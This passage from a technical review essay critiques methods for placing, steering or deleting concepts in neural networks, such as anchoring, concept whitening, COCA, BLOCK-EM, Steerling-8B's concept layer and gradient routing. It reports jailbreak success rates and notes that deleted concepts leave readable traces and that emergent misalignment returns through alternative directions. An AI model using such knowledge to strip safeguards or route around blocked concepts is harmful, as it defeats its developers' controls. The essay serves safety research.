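After suppression, the error on red was 0.284, close to the 0.25 expected if the decoder had no information about the colour and produced a middle grey. Suppression removes from each colour a component of length c, the colour's similarity to red. Squared error grows with c², so a colour at 45 degrees to red should have half of red's error. In the best network, squared similarity to red explained 99% of the variation in error across colours.

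In the networks without repulsion, deletion destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. These networks had put cyan at the negative end of the red axis, which no term in their loss covered. *Experiment 2.8*, a notebook from the same project, notes that deletion affects the whole dimension, not only its positive side. With both kinds of repulsion, the error on red rose to 0.343 and cyan survived.

After deletion, red comes out as an arbitrary colour instead of grey, because deletion happens before the network rescales z. Suppose red's code is (5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). Deletion leaves (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), which the network rescales to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the code for a different colour. The resulting colour depends on a tiny remainder that training did not constrain, which probably explains why deletion was less consistent between runs than suppression. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well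 a colour's similarity to red predicted its error (R²). It averaged 0.95 for suppression (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for deletion (standard deviation 0.15). Fraser has since reported that specifying a target colour for deleted inputs solves this problem, in progress notes on the project's Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*.

The rescaling also leaves a trace of the deleted concept. In the example, red's code is 0.1 long before rescaling, while other colours' codes would be much longer. Anyone who can read the activations before rescaling could still tell which inputs the network was meant to forget. Fraser and Wielopolski mention this risk and leave open whether an attacker could exploit it.

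I would trust the averages over the table, because the table describes hand-picked networks.

The researchers chose each one for its high selectivity, and computing selectivity requires a score for how red each colour is. The unsupervised VAEs had the same problem. Nobody has a graded deception score for every text, and a laboratory that can afford only one training run of a large model can't pick the best of 60 runs.

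The exponents also warrant some caution. The squared relationship for suppression follows from the geometry, but for deletion, Fraser and Wielopolski observed that error followed the cube of similarity and then offered a hypothesis to explain it. According to Manifund, anchoring lets a developer bound the side effects of an intervention before running it. The colour experiments support that claim better for suppression than for deletion.

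The method also works for concepts that need more than one direction. In another experiment, the researchers attracted vivid colours to a two-dimensional subspace, where the hues formed a colour wheel. Deleting both dimensions raised the error on red by 0.33 and on lime by 0.16, but did not change the error on black, grey or white. A developer could reserve a plane for the days of the week in the same way.

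### Red in a small transformer

An autoencoder with five numbers in its middle layer has no room to represent red anywhere else. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has far more room. In 2026, Fraser trained small transformers on equations such as "red + blue = purple", with 216 colours and 64-dimensional activations, again rescaled to length 1. About 0.12% of the equations had a label. The label applied to the whole equation rather than to the word "red", much as someone might label a paragraph deceptive without marking the deceptive words.

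In the first version, attraction acted equally on every position in a labelled equation, including the plus sign and the other colour. Red moved to its anchor but pulled the other colours with it. Adding repulsion restored most of the separation. The other fix used a soft minimum to concentrate the pull on the positions already closest to the anchor. Suppose the five positions in an equation have distances of 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 from the anchor. A plain average gives the closest position 20% of the pull. A soft minimum that weights each position by exp(−distance/0.2) gives it 92%. In Fraser's tests, this directed the pull to the red word whether it came first or second in the equation, but only the gentlest setting kept the reddish colours in a sensible order in every run.

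With these changes, red lay near its anchor, other colours were about as unaligned with it as in an ordinary network, and the model still mixed colours accurately. As of the latest progress notes, Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red. The experiments therefore show that red can be decoded at the chosen place, but not that the model uses that copy of red or that it has no other copy.

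A second copy of red would add very little to the network's loss. If red has a cosine of 0.99 with its anchor, the attraction penalty is only 0.01, yet a component of length 0.14 remains at right angles to the anchor. If that component points in a consistent direction, a later layer can learn to read red from it. Ablating the anchor direction and then rescaling to length 1 would make this component seven times as large. Repulsion doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps other colours out of red's dimension, and red can still use the other 63.

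Repulsion could even encourage a second copy of the concept in a language model, because it applies to every unlabelled example, including examples of the concept. This was harmless in the colour networks, since a given red has the same code whether or not it is labelled that time. Deceptive texts are more varied. If annotators label only blatant lies, subtle deception is always repelled, so training would push it out of the dimension reserved for deception.

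### Choosing the axes by whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for image classifiers in 2020, replaces a normalisation layer with two operations instead of adding an attraction penalty. Whitening first shifts and stretches the activations until every dimension has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions correlate. A rotation then aligns the average example of each concept with its own axis. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, which is the same freedom that the impossibility theorem relies on, so the method uses labelled examples to choose the rotation.

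Whitening can also make deletion cleaner. In the two-number example from the start, ablating deception also broke the later layer's finance detector, which needs a reading above 0.8. Suppose we instead whiten the four texts, zero the axis for deception and then undo the whitening. This moves every text to the average level of deception:

| Text, honest or deceptive | Finance reading, plain ablation | Finance reading, ablation after whitening |
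|---|---|---|
| not finance | 0 | 0.3 |
| finance | 0.64 | 1.3 |

The detector works again, and deception is gone. This succeeds because the two concepts were independent in the data, so whitening made their vectors perpendicular. If deceptive texts were more often about finance than other texts, zeroing the same axis would also remove some of the finance concept, just as it would after training with an independence penalty.

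Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, adapted concept whitening to language models that have already finished training. Their method, CALM, therefore finds directions and doesn't place them. It starts from the last layer's activations for three kinds of answer: harmful answers to harmful prompts, harmless answers to the same prompts, and answers to everyday prompts. After whitening, it removes the average everyday answer and finds the K main directions of the harmful answers and of the harmless ones. A rotation Q lines these up with the first 2K axes. For each new token, the model then computes

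x′ = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ

where μ is the mean activation, W does the whitening, and P zeroes the K harmful axes.

Belo and colleagues compared CALM with ProFS, an earlier method that removes harmful directions without whitening. They used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A good intervention should raise perplexity for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. On one data set, CALM had the best score in 17 of 24 cases, covering eight models and three measures. The most important measure is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the harmful answer than to the harmless one, and on it each method did better on four models.

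The count of 17 also favours a method with many settings. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, CALM won on all three measures, but with a different K each time. With K = 20, which gave the best score for harmful answers, the model preferred the harmful answer 25.4% of the time, up from 22.4% with no intervention. CALM did better on the base version of Llama 3, where the same setting lowered that rate from 77.9% to 44.7%, while ProFS lowered it to 58.5%. But this setting also doubled the perplexity of harmless answers. Whitening seems to help in some models, but the evidence doesn't show that it isolates harmfulness. CALM also acts only at the last layer, so any information about the harmful subject in earlier layers remains there.

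### Training text that names the harm

A developer can also try to reshape the representation through the training data. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Concept Concentration (COCA), which rewrites the answers in a safety training set. Each new answer lists the concepts in the request, checks whether any are unsafe, and then refuses or helps. This is meant to gather harmfulness into a linear subspace, where simple interventions can reach it. A later version of the paper, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

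The 2025 version motivates this with a theorem that can't be right as stated. It concerns erasing a concept so completely that not even a non-linear probe can find it. According to the theorem, any such erasure that keeps some information distorts the representation more than replacing every input with the same average vector. As a counterexample, let deception be (1, 0) and finance (0, 1), each present in half of all texts, independently. Setting the first number to 0.5 erases deception entirely and preserves finance, with an average squared distortion of 0.25. Replacing everything with the average gives 0.5. Erasure sometimes has to destroy useful information, but that depends on how the concepts are related in the data.

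The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 helpful ones, using methods that learn small changes to activations. They then tried six kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows average jailbreak success rates with LoFiT, which adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads.

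| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| With safety reasoning (an earlier method) | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| With COCA's list of concepts | 10.4% | 16.9% |

COCA made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks and barely changed their mathematics and coding scores. But the earlier method, which trains the model to reason about safety without COCA's format, achieved most of the same improvement. The list of concepts did help somewhat, since all six kinds of attack succeeded more often when the researchers replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase. Jailbreaks that hide a request in code still worked 36% of the time on Llama.

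The claim about geometry has weaker support. It rests on a plot of the two main directions of variation in one layer of Llama, where harmful and harmless prompts look better separated after COCA. Comparing linear and non-linear probes before and after training would have tested it properly. The refusals also have a simpler explanation. A model that has just written "extortion, illegal activity" can base its refusal on those words, even if training hasn't changed how it represents the request.

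COCA trains the model to recognise harm. Even if this makes harmfulness more linear, it suits monitoring and steering but not deleting dangerous knowledge. Knowing the direction may also help someone remove a safeguard.

### Other paths to the same behaviour

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) comes closest to answering whether a network will route around a blocked direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0 to about 40%. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32, they looked for features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one, and kept 20 of them.

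They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²

where zₖ is the feature's activation in the model being trained and zₖ,base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. Features that fall with misalignment have the mirror image of this penalty. The model can therefore use a feature as much as it did before, but pays for moving it further in the harmful direction.

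After one pass through the data, penalising the same 20 features, found using financial advice, reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. Penalising random features had little or no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning, the later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the model might have found other directions at or before layer 20.

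They tested the later layers by freezing them, and misalignment still returned. They then replaced the misaligned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's while it generated answers, and the misalignment disappeared. The signal must therefore have been present by layer 20. A new search at that layer found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training. These results are good evidence that misalignment returned through alternative directions. The evidence that the features kept their meaning is weaker. It is mainly that the autoencoder still reconstructed activations well, which doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing.

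The result doesn't transfer directly to anchoring. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features that helped the model with its training task, so learning substitutes improved its performance. Attraction to an anchor doesn't penalise the network for using the concept, so the network might well learn to represent it at the anchor. The pressure to learn substitutes would come after deletion, if someone continued to train the model on data where the concept is useful. In *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuning on 5,900 examples per subject was enough to bring misalignment back, and a model with a partial second copy of the concept would start closer to recovering it.

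Testing this on Fraser's colour transformer would take little compute. One could delete red's dimension, train a new probe for red on the other 63, and then resume training with the deleted dimension held at zero, counting the steps until the model can mix red again. The comparison should be an ordinary transformer with the best red direction a probe could find deleted. If both models relearn red equally fast, anchoring has made the concept easier to find without making it easier to remove.

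## Passing predictions through a layer of named concepts

Anchoring gives a concept a place in the network but doesn't make the network use what is stored there. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are designed to leave the network no choice. The first part of the model, φ, turns an input x into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second part, ψ, has to work out the answer from those scores alone:

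c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

One of their examples was grading arthritis from knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answer. If ψ is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of the scores, and a doctor who spots a wrong score can correct it and see how the answer changes.

Because ψ receives only the scores, it can't rely on a second copy of a concept stored elsewhere. But a score can contain information beyond the concept it's named for, a problem called concept leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. That same year, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the scores in such models often didn't depend on the parts of an image that a person would associate with the concept.

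### A score that carries a second concept

Suppose a filter has to flag financial scams, meaning texts that are both deceptive and about finance. Half of all texts are deceptive, half are about finance, and the two properties are independent. The filter's bottleneck has one concept, deception. Its final layer computes 200 × deception score − 192 and flags the text if the result is positive.

| Text | Deception score | Final layer | Flagged as a scam |
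|---|---|---|---|
| honest, not finance | 0.02 | −188 | no |
| honest, finance | 0.06 | −180 | no |
| deceptive, not finance | 0.94 | −4 | no |
| deceptive, finance | 0.98 | 4 | yes |

Every deception score is on the correct side of 0.5, but the second decimal place also encodes whether the text is about finance, and the final layer uses that information. Training hardly discourages this. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the average loss for these scores is 0.0410 nats. Scoring every deceptive text 0.96 and every honest one 0.04 would remove the extra information about finance, but would lower the loss only to 0.0408.

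The leak can cause errors when someone changes a score by hand. An operator who sees a score of 0.94 for a deceptive text about medicine might reasonably correct it to 1. The final layer then outputs 8, and the filter wrongly flags the text as a financial scam.

We can measure the leak in two ways. One is to calculate how much the score reveals about finance among texts with the same deception label. Here that is 1 bit, when it should be 0. The other is to round the scores to 0 or 1, retrain the final layer and see how much accuracy falls. Here it falls from 100% to 75%. The first measure requires labels for finance, so somebody has to suspect that leak already. The second needs no such labels, but it detects only leaks that help with the task.

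With Koh and colleagues' independent training, the final layer can't learn to use the information leaked in the second decimal place, because it trains on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores. The filter's accuracy would then also fall to 75%. Adding finance to the list of concepts would restore it, but the developer would have to know that finance was missing. Concept embedding models, from 2022, recover accuracy by giving each concept a vector instead of a single score, but a vector can also carry more unlabelled information. Another remedy, from 2024, adds unlabelled dimensions for whatever the named concepts miss and penalises any overlap between those dimensions and the named concepts.

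Rounding is less effective when the list of concepts is long. If the list included both "deception" and "dishonesty", a model could encode finance by making their rounded scores differ.

### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used the version with unlabelled dimensions to build Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. The model learns by filling in masked tokens and writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Its concept layer comes at the very end, between the transformer and the linear layer that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The concept layer splits the transformer's representation h into three parts:

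h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for 33,732 named concepts, with weights between 0 and 1. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels or names. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Later in training, the model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each token.

Since the last layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

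logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the last layer's vector for that token, so we can calculate exactly how much each named concept added to the logit for, say, "fraud". But the split would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. An exact split is therefore not evidence that the concepts have the right names or that the model relies on them.

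The residual also means that this layer is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense, since information without a named concept can still reach the output. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop part of the residual during training so that the model relies on it less. When they removed it entirely, the model became clearly worse. An advantage of these side channels is that a named concept is under less pressure to carry extra information when the model can put that information elsewhere.

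To measure how far predictions depend on concepts, they calculate

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second stage of training. This sounds as though named concepts account for most of each prediction, but the formula counts unnamed concepts too. It also ignores signs, so two contributions that cancel each other out both raise the score. The three invented logits below all score 0.875.

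| Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.75 | −1.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, named concepts account for three quarters of the logit. In the second, they account for a twentieth, and in the third, their contributions cancel out, leaving only the residual. A developer who wants to monitor named concepts would need the score for k̂ alone.

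Madsen and colleagues also write that the design "sidesteps superposition by construction", because each concept has its own vector. But 33,732 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a 4,096-dimensional representation, so steering along one will generally change the representation along others too.

### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Madsen and colleagues built one with language models. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and used a model to tag each passage with its subject, purpose, tone and other properties. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, used a model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and used it to label a training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

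About 33,606 of the 33,732 labels are content concepts from this process, mostly subjects such as branches of mathematics. The rest come from fixed lists: about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 described as "alignment-relevant". Madsen and colleagues don't name those eight in their account of the labelling. Anyone considering Steerling-8B for safety would first need to know whether deception is one of them and what instructions the labelling model received.

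The names seem reasonable. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted those words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names other people had written. The labels on individual passages are rougher. A language model judged them on unseen text and gave an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant the concept was moderately present.

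This procedure works better for topics than for behaviour. A passage about fraud contains words like "fraud" and "victim", but a fraudulent message avoids them. If one of the eight labels is "deception", it may therefore stand for text that discusses deception rather than text that deceives. Suppressing it could make the model less likely to discuss deception without making it less likely to deceive.

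### Four losses and what they leave open

The first loss is the ordinary one for predicting masked tokens. The second, the concept loss, compares the model's concept activations with the labels. Because a label covers a whole passage, the loss first combines the activations k_t of a concept at the passage's masked tokens:

activation for the passage = 1 − ∏(1 − k_t)

One token with an activation of 0.78 satisfies the label just as well as 150 tokens with activations of 0.01 each, so the label doesn't determine where in the passage the concept should be active.

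Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it predicts concepts well. The labelling model assigned about 8 concepts to each unseen passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002, because nearly all the correct answers are "absent". The concept loss is also a poor test for leakage, since leaking a whole second concept in the scam filter raised the loss by only 0.0002.

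The third loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correctly labelled named concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the residual. The fourth, the independence loss, penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. These two losses update only the part of the model that computes the unnamed concepts.

Covariance measures only linear dependence. Suppose we code deception as d and finance as f, each +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the two are independent and equally common. An unnamed concept could hold the product u = d × f. Its covariance with deception is the average of d × d × f, which is the average of f, or 0. Its covariance with finance is also 0, so the independence loss does not penalize u. But u × f = d, so anyone who can read u and f can recover deception perfectly, even after we set the named deception concept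 to zero.

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the last layer is linear. That choice is sensible for explaining a logit but much less suitable for deletion, since an attacker's probe doesn't have to be linear. Some linear dependence also remained. The independence loss was 1.55 after mid-training and rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions.

Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy to limit leakage. During training, they replaced the predicted concept activations with the true labels, always at first and later about half the time. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they let this share fall to zero early in training. They had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept the share at a half. This suggests that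 ordinary language training weakens the match between concepts and their names. However, the rating tests only each concept's vector, and they report no direct measure of what other information the activations carry.

### Steering towards a named concept

Steerling-8B's concept vectors are part of the model, so nobody has to estimate a steering direction afterwards. Madsen and colleagues rescale a concept's vector to length 1, multiply it by a strength and add it to the representation at every layer from a chosen one onwards. They set the strengths so that the largest effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept.

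They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
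| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers intervened. Training had not included this kind of intervention, so the researchers added short phases during mid-training that rewarded the model for responding to it. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24.

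Steering clearly makes the model write about the chosen concept. The concept came through more strongly than when it was in the prompt, but the writing was worse, and the combined score after mid-training was about the same as for prompting the earlier model. The test covers only steering towards a concept, while a safety team would more often want to steer away from one. It also doesn't measure what happens to other concepts. A random sample of 72 concepts has only about a 2% chance of including any of the eight alignment labels.

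### Correcting missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling-8B on a harder task, correcting wrong judgements by editing concepts. The researchers gave the model 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. They counted a response as detecting the hazard if it contained phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

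They tested edits on 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. The unedited model detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, they chose 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, and overwrote those activations with a fixed value at every token. They tried five values from 0 to 1, and the best was 0, which switches the chosen concepts off. They also tried a high but realistic value, the 95th percentile of each concept's activation in detected cases.

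| Edit | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Detected hazards lost, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to the 95th percentile | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

All three edits lost more detections than they gained. The hazard concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84), so knowing their names didn't help.

The reason is less clear, because the unedited model could barely do the task. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages. After the random edit, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its first answer barely predicted its second. We would expect similar results if the model were mostly guessing both times. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with random sampling and don't report running the unedited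 model again, so some of the corrections and losses may be ordinary variation between runs.

They attribute the failure to sparsity, since 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01. But a model that uses at most 32 of 33,732 concepts for each token leaves 99.9% unused by design. The average activation of the chosen concepts is more telling, at 0.053 in detected cases and 0.051 in missed ones. These concepts hardly distinguished the model's successes from its failures, so there was little reason to expect that changing them would turn one into the other.

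The two teams also intervened differently. One overwrote an activation at the concept layer, after the transformer had finished processing the message. If the other parts stay fixed, changing a concept's activation from k to α adds (α − k) times a fixed, token-specific amount to each token's logit. This can make words related to allergies more likely, but it can't make the model reprocess the message and detect an allergic reaction. If the software instead recalculates the residual after the edit, the change cancels out completely. Madsen and colleagues add a direction at many layers, so later layers can respond to it. Their task, writing about a subject, is also easier than judging a case correctly. Their success is therefore compatible with the failure in the medical test.

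Basu and colleagues describe the list as 33,732 medical concepts, but Madsen and colleagues, who built it, class only 8% of it as medicine. The medical test appeared in March 2026, months before Madsen and colleagues' full account of the model, and Basu and colleagues don't mention whether their copy had received the training that teaches it to respond to steering. A fairer test would inject the directions at several layers of the latest version, with random sampling turned off.

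Basu and colleagues' most striking figure comes from another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes on its activations scored a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time (the AUROC), but its responses detected only 45% of the hazards. They interpret this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC and detection rate measure different things, and a less restrictive list of phrases raised detection to 73%.

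The probes also had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of 83%. The probes reached 96% at the first layer, which suggests that wording alone was nearly enough. Some of the gap between the probes and the model is probably real, but nobody ran these probes on Steerling-8B, so the experiment doesn't show that it represented the hazards it missed.

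Steering worked better on Qwen. Basu and colleagues took the mean difference between detected and missed hazards and added a large multiple of it at one layer. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 detections. They computed the difference from labelled examples of the failure they wanted to fix, which may matter more than having a named concept built into the model.

### A layer of features without names

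Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a stricter bottleneck inside the network but don't name its features in advance. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Before every feed-forward block, their model replaces the representation with a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large fixed dictionary. The block receives only this sum, so any feature it uses must be in it, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards can miss features the network uses.

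Learning and storing a huge dictionary for every layer would be slow, so the model calculates most of the vectors from their index numbers. It writes a feature's number in binary and, for each coordinate, counts the 1s in a fixed selection of the digits. The coordinate is negative if the count is odd and positive if it is even. With four coordinates, for example, the selections might be digit 1, digit 2, digits 1 and 3, and digits 2 and 3.

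| Feature | Binary | Counts of 1s | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | ½(−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| 6 | 110 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ½(−1, −1, −1, −1) |

These two vectors are perpendicular. With d coordinates, the method can produce about d² vectors, and a careful choice of digits keeps the dot product of any two below 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value. This bound is about 0.04 for the largest models Mack and colleagues trained, which have 2,048 dimensions and 1.3 billion parameters. The model scores a small first group of features, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those, which avoids comparing the representation with every vector.

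Mack and colleagues tested the features on three simple tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". They could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than they needed with sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. The advantage was smallest on a task that depends mainly on attention, which the bottleneck doesn't restrict. Probes that used only a few features scored slightly higher with the bottleneck than with the autoencoders (0.80 against 0.79 and 0.77), but automatic descriptions of the bottleneck's features were less accurate (0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89).

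This design strengthens the safety proposal's case that the network uses its features, but developers would still have to find out what the features mean. The directions are fixed before training, but concepts are matched to them during training, and the matching could change from one run to the next. A feature's strength could also carry extra information, as the deception score did in the scam filter. Most features represent one concept when their weight is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Deleting such a feature would remove both concepts, just as deleting red also removed cyan from the colour networks. To remove only one, a developer would have to block just the positive or just the negative weights, then check whether the concept still reached the output through attention.

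## Confining a concept to reserved parameters

Gradient routing controls which parameters learn about a concept, whereas anchoring and concept layers control where the network represents it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed reserving part of a network for a subject such as virology, and training the network so that texts on that subject change only the reserved part. Deleting that part afterwards should remove what the network learned from those texts.

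In the forward pass of each training step, the network predicts the next token, which gives an error. In the backward pass, the software computes a gradient for every parameter, meaning the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where 0 blocks a change and 1 lets it through.

### A labelled and an unlabelled example

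Suppose a network has to learn one fact about virology, and its prediction is the sum of two weights, f in the reserved part and r in the rest. The correct prediction is 1, both weights start at 0, and each step adds a quarter of the current error to every weight that the mask leaves open. A text labelled "virology" can change only f, but an unlabelled virology text changes both weights because the software uses the label to decide which weights to mask.

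| Step | Virology text | Error before the step | f afterwards | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | labelled | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | unlabelled | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | labelled | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 4 | unlabelled | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

If training continues this way, f approaches 0.7 and r approaches 0.3, so deleting f leaves a prediction of 0.3. Data filtering, which discards the labelled texts and trains on the rest, does worse here because the unlabelled texts would push r to 1, and the network would predict the fact perfectly.

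Routing does better because f also takes part in the forward pass for unlabelled texts. By step 2, f has removed a quarter of the error, which leaves less for r to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled texts create useful features in the reserved region, and those features improve predictions on related unlabelled texts, so training stores less of the same knowledge elsewhere. The effect may be stronger in a real network than in this example, because unlabelled texts that activate the reserved features may also strengthen them.

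An earlier method, DEMix, gives each subject its own module and uses only one module per layer for any text. In the example, f would then not be used to predict unlabelled texts, and r would again rise to 1. Cloud and colleagues compared the methods on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. DEMix failed unless every such story had a label. When labels were incomplete, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also did more damage to the model's predictions of other stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

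Absorption also extends to related concepts, which is harder to control. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to the first entry of the activations in layers 6 to 18. Adding a number to that entry then made the model write about California. But the tokens most closely aligned with the entry also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed. Cloud and colleagues present this as a strength because a narrow label captured a broader concept, but a developer who wants to delete California and keep Texas needs an entry that is exclusive to California.

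Their largest test routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a few reserved units in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so at first it did more damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. After some retraining on general text and two virology papers, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The virology gap was nearly as large (0.17) on tokens they had not routed, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of the 20 routed tokens. The comparison between virology and general text is biased in the method's favour, though, because two papers give a model much less to relearn from than 32 steps of varied general text.

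### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) introduced a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. The 2024 experiments blocked gradients at the activations, which also cut off part of the signal that earlier layers learn from, and still let hazardous texts change some parameters outside the reserved region. The newer method computes all the gradients normally, then zeroes those of the protected parameters. It also treats texts known to be safe differently from unlabelled ones.

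| Training text | Reserved parameters in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | on | reserved only |
| Unlabelled | on | all |
| Labelled safe | set to zero | all except reserved |

The last row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so deletion is less of a shock.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The researchers hid the labels of some Spanish texts and measured how much Spanish the model retained after deletion. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model retained as much as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first, here about 0.7%, leakage. To do as well, a filter could miss at most 0.13% of all the Spanish text. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with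 up to 40% unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The same study looked for absorption in the gradients. Relative to parameter size, unlabelled Spanish texts mostly changed the reserved parameters, even with no mask applied. However, the model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where new texts would push an already specialised model, but not how specialisation develops when labels are missing.

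Wikipedia gave a more realistic test, because an article that a classifier doesn't label as biology can still contain biology. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. With its reserved parameters deleted, the masked model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, while the filtered models matched one trained with 4 to 5%. In the neighbouring sciences, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one.

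The model had never learned some of the biology that deletion appeared to remove. Even before deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, probably because so few parameters were available for learning biology. With looser masking, the model knew much more biology when the reserved parameters were active, and deleting them still removed most of that knowledge.

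To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an unfiltered model on biology.

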